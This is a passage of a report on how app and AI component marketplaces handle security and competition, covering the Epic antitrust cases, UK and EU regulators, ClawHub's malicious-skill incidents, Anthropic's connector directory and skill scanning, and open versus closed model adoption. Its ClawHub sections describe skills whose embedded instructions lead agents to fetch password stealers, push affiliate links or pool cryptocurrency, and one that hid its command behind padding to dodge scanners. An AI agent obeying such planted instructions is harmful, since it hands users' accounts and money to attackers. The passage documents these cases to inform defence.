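A 2018 incident supports Google's claim that distribution outside a vetted store carries risks even when the publisher is honest. Epic released Fortnite for Android that year through an installer on its own website instead of through Google Play. A Google engineer soon found that, on Samsung phones, another app could trick the installer into installing malware in place of the game. Epic fixed the flaw within about two days. The incident doesn't explain why Google paid game developers to stay on Google Play, because those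 payments didn't make phones safer.

Donato's October 2024 remedy required Google to carry rival stores inside Google Play in the United States and give them access to its catalogue of apps. Google objected that this would endanger users. Donato let Google screen the stores and their apps, as long as the checks were comparable to those for Google Play and Google could prove they were strictly necessary. An appeals court upheld the verdict and the remedy in July 2025.

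The two companies then proposed a milder settlement, alongside an $800 million business partnership. *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that they withdrew the proposal in July 2026. The economist Nancy Rose had told the court that the settlement was unlikely to help rivals overcome their "long-standing network-effect disadvantage" quickly enough. In her view, the incumbent store's existing users and apps held rivals back, regardless of the rivals' safety records.

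Rival stores began to appear in Google Play on 22 July. They must block malware, and Brome (2026) notes in *Google Relents on Third-Party App Stores in the US* that they must also meet Google's security and policy requirements. So Google remains a gatekeeper even though it must admit competitors. App developers can opt out of appearing in the rival stores.

The dispute has since moved to how easily people can find and install rival app stores. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*, describes a hearing on 13 August at which Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps" and found Walmart but no rival app stores. Users also had to press an extra button to install a rival store, and a banner asked whether they were looking for something else. Donato called the banner friction with "no purpose whatsoever" and gave Google a week to make changes.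 He has also asked for monthly reports on the three-year order, according to Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*. Those reports could be useful evidence on this question if they cover both installs of rival stores and the malware found in them.

Apple's case differed from Google's in ways unrelated to security, so its better result does not show that it had the better security argument. The judge in Apple's case measured competition across all mobile gaming, where Apple held a little over half the market, while the Google jury considered only Android app distribution, which Google dominated. Apple had also never let anyone else distribute iPhone apps, so it had no deals with phone makers for a court to examine. A marketplace owner might conclude that starting closed is legally safer, which is a reason for closure unrelated to malware.

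### British and European regulators

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a year-long study of Apple's and Google's mobile businesses in June 2022. It did not dispute that app review protects users, but it was sceptical of Apple's security argument for a rule about a component. The rule required every iPhone browser, including Chrome and Firefox, to use WebKit, Apple's own software for displaying web pages. Apple said this vertical integration kept users safer because one update could fix a flaw in every browser at once.

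The CMA replied that the evidence it had seen did not suggest any material difference in security between WebKit and its rivals. A single engine also means that one flaw affects every browser on the phone until Apple repairs it, a weakness that Brolley and colleagues identify in any common security system. In March 2025 a CMA inquiry found that Apple's rule requiring iPhone browsers to use WebKit harmed competition between browsers. That October the CMA designated both Apple and Google as having "strategic market status", which allows it to impose rules on their conduct.

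The European Commission tested a related claim in its 2018 decision against Google. Phone makers that wanted Google's apps had to promise not to sell any device running an unapproved version of Android. Google said that incompatible versions would stop apps from working properly, an argument about reliability more than malware. The Commission found that Google had produced no credible evidence of this, and that Google could have set technical standards for devices carrying its own apps without banning unapproved versions on other devices. The EU's General Court largely upheld the decision in 2022.

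The burden of proof differed between these cases. Epic had to prove that a less restrictive system would work, and it failed to do so. In the Commission's case, and under Donato's order, Google had to prove that its restrictions were needed. Japan's 2024 smartphone law takes the same approach, allowing Apple and Google to restrict rivals on security grounds only if a less restrictive measure would not readily achieve the aim. The side with the burden of proof will usually lose when the evidence is as thin as it was on the Mac.

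### The reply from security researchers

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, rejected app store owners' security argument in a letter to the US Senate in early 2022, when Congress was considering bills to open app stores. He called their warnings "false and disingenuous" and said they were motivated by self-interest. He argued that store monopolies cannot protect users from every risk and often keep out tools that would make people safer. For example, Apple removed VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017, though it did so to comply with Chinese law.

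The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the appeals court that people have different security needs and that a single store prevents the market from meeting them (EFF, 2022). A journalist worried about surveillance and a parent worried about scams may well want different checks, and a rival store could specialise in either. The EFF also said that Apple applied its rules inconsistently and explained them poorly.

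Schneier went further and said that the risks of sideloading were small compared with its benefits. Neither the trial evidence nor the 2020 Android study supports that claim for unrestricted sideloading, and even Epic's own expert would not defend unrestricted sideloading. Schneier's argument is much stronger for rival stores that check what they list. The appeals court came close to agreeing when it considered combining Apple's review with outside distribution.

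### Security and revenue as motives

Apple's records suggest that it had different motives for different restrictions. Security was one reason for reviewing apps. Jobs worried publicly about "malicious applications", and the judge accepted that review caught deceptions the operating system would miss. Revenue explains the commission and the limits on outside payment far better than security does. The ban on other stores served both aims, and the documents do not show whether Apple would have kept it if the store had earned nothing. Google's warnings on sideloaded apps may have had a safety purpose, but its deals with phone makers and developers protected its income.

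Neither case shows a particular attack leading an owner to close an open marketplace. Apple's store was closed from the start, and Google made its deals in response to competition. The records are therefore better evidence about why owners keep control than about whether malware causes them to take it.

Court records are also a poor guide to marketplaces that earn no commission. Games brought in about 70% of the App Store's revenue, so Apple had a lot to lose from a rival game store. npm and PyPI take no commission, so any commercial motive for tightening their rules would have to be a different one, such as steering publishers towards the owner's paid build service. Lawsuits also tend to target large, profitable platforms. Nobody goes to court over a small registry that introduces an identity check or shuts down, so the records would not include closures caused by security costs alone.

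The judge's 2021 finding that only a person could decide whether an app's requests suited its purpose may matter more for AI components than it did for phones. The need for human reviewers made full review expensive, which helped Apple's case. Scanners that use language models now attempt the same judgement on agent skills, but they flag so many harmless ones that people would still have to check many results. If false alarms became rare enough, independent marketplaces could afford the kind of review that Apple gave as a reason for having only one store, and the next challenger could prove step 3 much more easily.

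## How AI component marketplaces have responded

Like npm and PyPI, most AI component marketplaces have no commission revenue to protect. Their histories are short, and ClawHub's is the most useful because ClawHub went from almost no checks to daily scanning within a month of a public scandal.

### ClawHub's first scandal

Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw as a weekend project, and it spread quickly under its earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. Unit 42 found that skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, run with all of the agent's access to files, commands and logged-in accounts, because nothing isolates a skill from the agent. A malicious skill can therefore do harm without exploiting a software flaw if the agent or the user follows its instructions.

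In the ClawHavoc campaign of February 2026, the instructions were disguised as a "prerequisite". Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, reports that Koi traced 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found to this campaign. The skills told Mac users to paste a command into the terminal, which fetched a password stealer that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. According to Unit 42, some early skills also set up a scheduled job that kept contacting the attackers after the user had removed the skill. Deleting a listing protects later users but does not stop jobs already set up on other users' computers.

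OpenClaw responded the same month by sending every published skill to VirusTotal. OpenClaw describes the process in roughly these steps:

1. ClawHub bundles the skill's files and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the files changes.
2. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database and uses the stored verdict if there is one.
3. Otherwise it uploads the whole bundle, and a language model assesses what the skill and its scripts actually do.
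4. ClawHub approves skills that the model judges harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones.
5. It scans every active skill again each day.

Unit 42 says that the February findings prompted this change, and OpenClaw's announcement mentions documented attacks on AI agent platforms. The link between failure and reaction is about as clear as it was for npm's publishing rules after Shai-Hulud. But the reaction was mild. OpenClaw announced no new limit on who could publish, and skills judged harmless were released automatically. OpenClaw also warned that plain-language instructions in a skill could direct an agent to do harm without matching any virus signature.

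### What got past the scans

Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May and found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a charting service for investors, and used the same false prerequisite as ClawHavoc. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. The attackers reused the old template with a new server and different malware.

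A third skill, omnicogg, put its malicious command at the start of a file and followed it with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. The security firm JFrog had publicly described the skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub could have caught it by checking published security research. Microsoft's Edge store made a similar mistake when it kept extensions that Google had already removed as malware.

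The other two contained no conventional malware. Money-radar offered to compare banks, brokers and crypto exchanges. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and told the agent always to use the links that earned the publisher a commission. Letssendit got agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator then bought a new token at the lowest price before giving the agents any, and could sell at a profit if outside buyers mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Daily scans don't catch changes to money-radar's products, because the list is on the publisher's server and the skill's files stay the same.

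OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills, and NVIDIA's analysis tool now runs on all of them. Five skills among tens of thousands do not give a failure rate, especially since Unit 42 was looking for evasive ones. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, also sells protection against malicious skills, including a product from Koi, the firm behind the February count. The individual cases are still good evidence because other researchers can check them using the file fingerprints Unit 42 published.

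### Growth, and a new home for OpenClaw

ClawHub's catalogue grew roughly 23-fold between early February and May, while researchers were reporting malware in it. Use of ClawHub is harder to track. OpenClaw claimed 4.5 million new installations of its agent a week when it became a non-profit in July, but one person can install the agent several times, and not every user adds skills from ClawHub.

Growth this fast could hide a loss of confidence. If the number of agents rose tenfold while each one installed half as many ClawHub skills, total installs would still rise fivefold. Comparing installs per active agent in January and March would be a better test, but OpenClaw's announcements don't include those figures.

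OpenClaw's ownership also changed. On 15 February, less than two weeks after the malicious skills made the news, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger would join the company. Altman promised that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project" with OpenAI's support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*).

On his website, steipete.me, Steinberger wrote that OpenAI was the best place to pursue his vision and expand its reach. Fortune (2026) reports that he was losing up to $10,000 a month on servers and had also heard from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The attacks must have made a project of this size harder to run, so they may have contributed to his move to OpenAI. But money and ambition would explain the move even without the attacks, much as a shortage of funds explains the sale of npm.

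OpenAI did not acquire OpenClaw; Steinberger wrote that "OpenAI hired me, not OpenClaw". The OpenClaw Foundation has sponsors instead of owners, and now has its first full-time team. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, became a sponsor in September. *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (Watt, 2026) lists governance and runtime security among the sponsorship's aims. *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (InfoQ, 2026) lists skills, plugins and security among the changes in the new version.

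Critics had asked whether Steinberger was selling out to one of the large companies his project challenged. The foundation's legal form is evidence against that. But OpenAI still employs Steinberger and supports the project, so it may have more influence than its formal rights suggest.

### How other marketplaces check files and publishers

Hugging Face also uses VirusTotal, but according to OpenClaw, only to look up file hashes. A lookup recognises only files that someone has already submitted, so an attacker can avoid a match by changing a single byte. ClawHub's scan should catch more because it also analyses new bundles.

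Hugging Face has another defence that skill marketplaces can't copy. Many older model files use Python's pickle format, which can run code when someone loads the file. Hugging Face developed safetensors, a format that stores only the model's numbers and cannot run code, so anyone can still publish and nobody has to judge whether the publisher is honest. The format doesn't stop someone from training harmful behaviour into those numbers. Skill marketplaces can't remove the instructions from skills in the same way, because users install skills for their instructions.

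MCP registries have focused more on identity. The official MCP Registry, which is open, requires publishers to prove that they own their domain, for example by adding a DNS record. Anthropic's curated directory of "connectors" (MCP servers that work with its Claude products) is less strict on this point. Anthropic states that the directory does not require this proof, although its policy does require developers to confirm that they control the addresses their software connects to.

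Proof of domain ownership stops a stranger from publishing under a known company's name. It does little against criminals who buy their own domains, which can cost about $10 a year, or against someone who takes over an honest publisher's account. Android's new check goes further by asking for a legal name and address. Of these controls, domain proof probably excludes the fewest honest publishers and is therefore least likely to concentrate supply.

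### The directory that Anthropic curates

In December 2025, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and just over 75 connectors in Claude's directory. The directory therefore listed less than 1% of public servers. Many developers may never have applied, so Anthropic had not necessarily rejected the rest.

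Anthropic's connector directory now has two levels of review. When a developer submits a server, Anthropic automatically scans it for compliance with its policy and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. An automatic assessment then picks out connectors that seem highly useful to Claude users, and reviewers test every tool in them. Those that pass become "Verified". Anthropic says that verification "isn't a security audit" and that developers can change a connector's tools afterwards. Some users will probably assume the checkmark guarantees more than it does.

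The connectors in Claude's directory are vetted, but a user can also add any MCP server as a custom connector if they have its address.

Anthropic also excludes whole categories of software, including software that transfers money or cryptocurrency and software that exists mainly to advertise. These two bans would have kept out letssendit and money-radar without anyone proving bad intent, which is an advantage over scanning, but they also keep out legitimate payment tools. A third ban covers most software that uses AI to generate images, video or audio. The policy gives no reason for this ban, which has no obvious connection with malware and is an example of how a gatekeeper that starts with security can easily end up setting rules about other things.

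Under the directory's terms, Anthropic may remove any listing at any time for any reason. It has no obligation to monitor what it lists, and developers must compensate it for claims arising from their software. These terms raise the liability problem that Hua and Spier analyse, because a customer harmed by a malicious connector is left with the loss if the developer has disappeared. Anthropic still has a reputation to protect and says in its policy that it continually reviews listed software, but the contract gives it little financial reason to do so.

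The directory could also concentrate use for reasons unrelated to attacks. Anthropic ranks connectors by usage, and Claude can suggest them to users during a chat. Verified connectors can have features that Community ones don't, such as embedded web pages. A connector with an early lead could therefore rank higher, earn the checkmark, gain features and attract still more users. Anthropic says that listing is free, everyone goes through the same review and it never recommends one connector over another. Equal entry rules don't prevent this concentration, because connectors that are already popular rank higher. Anthropic shows developers how much their own servers are used, but the total use of the ten largest connectors would show whether the market is concentrating.

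### Companies' own catalogues

Companies that use AI agents have started to control which components their employees can use. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that organisations on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans could now manage skills centrally. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* advises companies to keep an internal registry of each skill's purpose, owner and version. It also recommends that someone other than the author read every file, run the scripts in isolation and look for hidden instructions. Companies are advised to pin each skill to a specific version, because otherwise a colleague's new upload immediately changes what their agents do.

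Reviewing skills costs a small firm more per employee than it costs a large one. Suppose a review costs $150 in staff time, and a firm uses 50 skills that each change four times a year. The 200 reviews cost $30,000 a year, which is $15 per employee in a firm of 2,000 people and $3,000 per employee in a firm of ten. A small firm will either skip the reviews or use far fewer skills.

A company might approve only a few skills even if none were ever malicious. Each skill's description takes up some of the model's attention, and Claude may choose the wrong skill if it has too many options. Requests through Anthropic's API can also include at most 20 skills.

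If companies fill short approved lists with the best-known suppliers, use will become more concentrated. This happened for a few months in 2018, when websites cut back on outside code after the EU began enforcing its privacy law. Companies could instead write most of their skills themselves, which would reduce use of all outside suppliers. Approved lists are private, so the AI companies that host them are best placed to find out which is happening.

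### A malware check for larger customers

An automatic scanner could reduce the small firm's disadvantage, but Anthropic includes its scanner only in the Enterprise plan, according to its *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. Since October 2026, the scanner has been on by default for Enterprise customers that had not already chosen a setting. Claude examines each third-party skill or plugin that someone uploads or edits and returns "pass", "warn" or "fail". Most scans take one or two minutes, and they cost Enterprise customers nothing extra.

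Even Enterprise customers get only partial coverage. Anthropic does not scan MCP servers, skills already in use when the customer turned scanning on, or skills uploaded through the API. Scanning is also unavailable to organisations that manage their own encryption keys, require Anthropic to keep no data, or use the settings for complying with US health-privacy law. Some of the customers with the most sensitive data therefore have to read the files themselves.

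Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) criticises the restriction. It reports that the Team plan is for 2 to 150 people, while Enterprise requires at least 20 seats, so a ten-person firm would have to pay for twice as many seats as it needs. Microsoft, however, scans every extension in the marketplace for its VS Code editor, free for all users. ClawHub also shows scan results to everyone, so on this point an open marketplace does more for small users than a paid service does. The criticism holds up, but Anthropic screens submissions to its own directory whatever plan the customer has, so the gap mainly concerns skills that employees get elsewhere.

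For those skills, Novaknown quotes Anthropic's advice to use only skills "you created yourself or obtained from Anthropic", or to audit them thoroughly. A firm that follows this advice but can't afford the audit would move from independent publishers to Anthropic's own skills, even if no one banned the independents. This is closer to the predicted shift toward large suppliers than anything that happened on ClawHub. But it is only advice, and how many small firms follow it is unknown. Many may ignore the risk, as Stallman expected most users to do.

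### Standards that moved to a foundation

AI companies have also given up control of some of the standards that components depend on. In December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg backed it. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol. The foundation had ten projects by October 2026, including new ones from Alibaba and Hugging Face (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

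On 22 October 2026, Anthropic also donated Agent Skills, the standard format for skills, to the Agentic AI Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), it transferred the name and logo, the GitHub organisation and the web domain. More than 70 agent products support the format, and publishers have released a million skills, which together have nearly 280 million installs.

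Anthropic no longer owns either standard, but its staff still have a large role. When it donated MCP, it said the protocol's governance would stay the same, with the existing maintainers in charge. One of MCP's two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra, works for Anthropic. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain Agent Skills as individuals. Jones writes in *Agent Skills* that a technical steering committee drawn from several companies will guide the standard. The committee's independence will become clearer when the companies disagree about a change that would cost one of them money.

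Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, said the move would keep MCP open and neutral as it became critical infrastructure, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. LeMagIT's *Anthropic confie la recette des skills à l'Agentic AI Foundation (Linux Foundation)* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to avoid proprietary lock-in with Agent Skills. No one gave fear of attacks as a main reason, though a proposed roadmap includes security guidance for people who write and install skills.

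The foundation oversees the standards but not most of the places where people find components. It can't remove a malicious skill from ClawHub or a bad connector from Claude's directory. The official MCP Registry is an exception, since it belongs to the MCP project.

A common format helps users switch products and publishers reach users of many products, which should work against concentration. It also helps attackers reach those users. Novaknown notes that Snyk named users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, among the targets of the malicious skills it found. In the model by Comino and colleagues, connecting platforms increases the risk of a breach most when the platforms can leave users with the loss, as the terms of Anthropic's directory largely do.

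MCP's transfer came before the ClawHub scandal, so it was not a response. Anthropic gave away the Agent Skills format after eight months of reports about malicious skills, though it could have kept it. In the same month, it turned on scanning by default for Enterprise customers. A company can make a standard more open while making its own product more restrictive, so neither move alone shows which way the market is going.

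### Buying the makers of developer tools

AI companies have also bought firms that make open developer tools, a form of vertical integration. In December 2025 Anthropic bought Bun, whose software runs JavaScript programs and installs packages from npm. Claude Code already depended on Bun, and Anthropic said the purchase would make Claude Code faster and more stable. Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, wrote that the company had no revenue and would no longer have to work out how to earn any.

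On 19 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Astral, which makes uv, a popular installer for Python packages, and Ruff, a tool that checks Python code. OpenAI wanted to bring these tools closer to Codex, its coding agent. Neither company gave malicious components as a reason for the purchase. The announcement came five days before the first LiteLLM attack, so it can't have been a response to it.

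OpenAI did give security as a reason for another purchase that month, that of Promptfoo, which makes an open-source tool that tests AI applications for weaknesses, such as obeying instructions hidden in a document. OpenAI was buying a way to test its customers' AI systems, not replacing a supplier that attackers had compromised.

Owning an installer could still affect security, because the installer controls which package versions are fetched and whether their scripts run. Bun belonged to a small independent company, before Anthropic bought it, when it began blocking most packages' installation scripts by default. That was well before npm, which has a wealthy owner, adopted a similar default in 2026. Both buyers promised to keep the tools open source, and the licences allow others to continue development if the owners lose interest.

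### Which outcome each response fits

The table sorts the responses into the four outcomes. "None" means that the change fits none of them.

| Response | Date | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry requires proof of domain ownership | 2025 onward | Gatekeeping, by identity only | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face checks files against VirusTotal's database | By February 2026 | Shared safeguards | OpenClaw |
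| ClawHub scans every skill and blocks malicious ones | February 2026 | Gatekeeping with an outside scanner | OpenClaw |
| NVIDIA helps to screen ClawHub skills | June 2026 | Shared safeguards | Unit 42 |
| OpenClaw becomes a non-profit | July 2026 | None; several companies sponsor it | OpenClaw |
| Anthropic reviews and labels connectors | 2025 onward | Gatekeeping | Anthropic |
| Companies manage skills centrally | December 2025 | Gatekeeping by each customer | SiliconANGLE |
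| Anthropic scans skills for Enterprise customers | August 2026; default since October | Gatekeeping, on one plan | Anthropic, Novaknown |
| MCP moves to the Agentic AI Foundation | December 2025 | None; joint control of a standard | Anthropic |
| Agent Skills moves to the same foundation | October 2026 | None yet; shared safeguards if the security guidance appears | Anthropic |
| Anthropic buys Bun | December 2025 | Vertical integration | Anthropic's and Bun's announcements |
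| OpenAI agrees to buy Astral | March 2026 | Vertical integration | OpenAI's announcement |

Market concentration isn't in the table because none of these sources reports suppliers' shares of use before and after a response. Some of the changes may have increased concentration without anyone measuring it.

Several responses are too recent to judge. The planted skill that passed NVIDIA's scanner in June appeared at about the time ClawHub's partnership with NVIDIA began, so it is little evidence of how ClawHub's screening works now. Another audit of ClawHub using Koi's definition of a malicious skill would be more informative. Anthropic's default scanning is two months old, and Anthropic has not said how many skills it has blocked or how often customers allow them anyway. The Agent Skills standard has been with the foundation for only six weeks.

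Bun, bought a year ago, is the oldest of the purchases and the easiest to follow because its code is public. A change in its licence, or a feature that worked only with Claude Code, would be an early sign that Anthropic was using the tool to favour its own products. If Anthropic extended its scanner to the Team plan, researchers could compare small firms' use of independent skills before and after. A rise would suggest that the lack of a malware check had been keeping those firms away from independent publishers.

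## Why AI buyers choose closed or open models

If insecure components were driving buyers toward closed suppliers, buyers should cite security as a reason and use more closed products. Models are the best AI component for testing this. Buyers can often choose between a closed model, which runs only where its maker allows, and an open-weight model of similar ability, and several companies publish figures on which kind their customers choose.

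### What buyers say about security

McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* summarises an early 2025 survey of more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries, which the firm ran with the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The most common concerns were cybersecurity (62%), regulatory compliance (54%) and intellectual property (50%). McKinsey describes these as concerns "when engaging with AI tools", which could include closed tools. Despite these concerns, 76% of respondents expected their organisations to use more open-source AI in the next few years.

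A newer survey covers 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. The research firm SlashData ran it with Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% of these developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the difficulties they reported with open models. Each developer could name several.

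| Difficulty with open models | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model performance | 17% |
| No major difficulty | 12% |

Security came second here, but the top few difficulties are nearly tied, because even a random sample of this size has a margin of error of about two points. The answers varied more by region. Security, privacy or compliance was the leading difficulty in South Asia, at 39%, but only 18% in Greater China named it.

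Mozilla also compared developers who had stopped using open models with those who still used them. The two groups mentioned cost and compliance about equally often, but those who had stopped mentioned operational problems more often. This is the most direct survey evidence on the question, and it suggests that security worries are common among users of open models but are not the reason they leave. The comparison leaves out developers who were too worried to try an open model.

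Large companies gave security more weight. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey for the venture capital firm a16z of 100 senior executives at the world's largest companies. Over a third preferred closed models, mainly because of the pace of improvement in quality, a shortage of AI staff and data security. The last reason surprised Wang and colleagues. About 80% were comfortable getting models directly from the companies that make them, up from about 40% in March 2024. The sample was small and not random, and a16z invests in OpenAI.

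These three surveys measure different things, so the fall from 62% in McKinsey's to 26% in Mozilla's is not a trend. A manager can be concerned about security without having trouble with it in daily work. Neither the Mozilla category nor the executives' "data security" specifies the threat, so respondents might be thinking of a supplier reading their documents, a regulator's fine, or malware in a downloaded file. None of the surveys reports a question about malicious components.

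Only the SlashData survey took place after the ClawHavoc campaign and the first attack on LiteLLM, so the other two cannot show whether those attacks changed anyone's mind. OSI's *The 2026 State of Open Source Report* (2026) found that more than 700 users of open-source software were also dealing with security risk and compliance, but most kept relying on open-source software. The report covers software in general.

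### Security as a reason to choose open models

For some buyers, security is a reason to choose an open model. A company that runs one on its own computers doesn't have to send customer records or source code to an outside supplier. According to Mozilla, cost and privacy were developers' top two reasons for choosing a model, and 47 countries now restrict foreign processing of critical work. A bank in such a country could comply by running an open-weight model within its borders, but it could use a closed model only if the maker offered it there.

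Suppliers also describe buyers as concerned about their data. In Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?*, John Mao of the data company Vast Data says that buyers care more about assurances on how suppliers use their data than about whether the weights are open. Kevin Cochrane of the cloud provider Vultr expects companies to run about 20% of their AI work, the part involving their most confidential data, on open models. Both firms sell infrastructure that such customers would need.

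Keeping data in-house can increase exposure to malicious components. A company that uses a closed model over the internet mostly has to trust one supplier. If it runs its own model, it also needs a model server, a library to connect the model to its programs, and the packages that both depend on. In the March attack on LiteLLM, one such library, thieves stole keys from people who ran it on their own machines. A buyer who cites "security" in a survey might therefore be choosing a closed service to avoid supply-chain attacks or an open model to keep data confidential.

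### What customers actually use

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), the best-known study of model usage, found that customers chose closed models over open ones that were both cheaper and better. Its data came from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models through one interface and carried just under 1% of the market. Suppliers charge by the token, a piece of text roughly the length of a word. On average, closed models handled 80% of the tokens at about six times the price of open ones.

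Those two figures imply that nearly all the money went to closed models. If open models cost $1 per million tokens and closed ones $6, then 80 million closed-model tokens would cost $480 and 20 million open-model tokens would cost $20. Closed models would take 96% of the spending, which agrees with the finding of over 95%.

Open models usually matched the best closed ones on standard tests within three to six months. Nagle and Yue looked for cases where customers paid more for a closed model that scored worse than an available open one. They estimated that switching in those cases would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. The estimated savings on OpenRouter were only $104 million to $146 million, so the market-wide estimate depends on other customers having chosen in the same way.

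Nagle and Yue could not tell why customers paid more for closed models. They suggest switching costs, trust in a brand and aversion to foreign models as possible reasons. Nagle added "perceived safety" and suppliers' "contractual assurances" in remarks to ITPro. A contractual assurance gives the buyer someone to hold responsible, which matters even if the closed model is no safer. Websites that dropped small vendors when the EU's privacy law took effect may have done so for a similar reason.

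Open-weight models' share of use has since grown. Vercel, the cloud company behind skills.sh, runs a gateway like OpenRouter's and reports its traffic every month. Open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to over 70% by October.

| Vercel's gateway, 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
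| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| Reported in October | over 70% | not reported |

The April and June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), the July figures from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), the August figures from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and the last row from heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

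The increase came in the months after ClawHavoc and the LiteLLM attack, though open models could have grown faster without those attacks. Vercel attributes the July rise in spending to two new Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which could do long tasks that customers had given to closed models. This suggests that open models' limited abilities had been a bigger obstacle than security fears, at least for customers of this gateway.

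Closed models still receive most of the spending. The August figures imply that a token from a closed model cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open model. In July the closed-model maker Anthropic received 65% of spending and processed 30% of tokens. OpenRouter's own study, *State of AI* (2026), found a similar split, with closed models used for high-value tasks and open ones for high-volume, lower-value work. A customer can therefore use a closed model for its hardest problems and a cheap open one for routine work.

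Large companies have moved in the same direction but not as far. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports that the open-weight share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November among customers of Databricks, a data-management company. The figures cover only models that Databricks hosts, so customers could start using an open model without running it themselves or dealing with a new supplier. That removes several of the difficulties in Mozilla's survey. Databricks also profits when customers use the models it hosts.

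These figures cover small parts of the market. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, says it handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customers' customised models alone, while all of OpenRouter handles about 30 trillion. Gateways also attract customers who like to compare models, and Vercel says switching on its gateway takes a one-line change. A company with years of work built around one supplier's model would find switching harder and may never appear in the data.

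### Few suppliers of open models

Buyers can shift to open models and still rely on large suppliers. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 80 trillion of them, or 38%. That share alone adds about 1,470 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, on which a monopoly scores 10,000.

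A leading developer of open-weight models has less power over its customers because other firms can host the same model. If DeepSeek raised its prices, customers could keep using its model through another host, and several hosts already compete to serve the popular open models. Customers of a closed model can't switch hosts unless its maker licenses others. But an error or hidden behaviour in DeepSeek's weights would affect customers of every host, so the safety risk is as concentrated as the use of the model.

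The leaders also change quickly. McKinsey found in January 2025 that the open tools companies used most came from Meta and Google. Mozilla reported that by August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese open-weight models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service, also found frequent turnover among leading models and their makers. High concentration in one month may therefore be a poor guide to the market over the next year.

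Hugging Face downloads are another common measure of concentration among open models, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) studies power and participation in that ecosystem. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems inflate the counts, as they do for packages, and a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

Derivative models, which people build from an existing model, are a better sign of commitment. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), Hugging Face counted more than 151,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family, with roughly 200 more appearing each day. Each derivative may have a different publisher, so the market could be open for derivatives but concentrated for the base models beneath them, much as Android has many device makers but one main operating system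 developer.

### Limits on Chinese models

The strongest security-based push against open models has come from the US government and concerns Chinese developers. In July 2026, officials considered using procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings to discourage companies from using Chinese models, according to an Axios report relayed in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the department had not done so by mid-October. The measures in use were narrower, such as bans on government purchases.

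A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), published on 20 November, found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. It attributes their spread to cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best models. It also warns that their security properties can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss.

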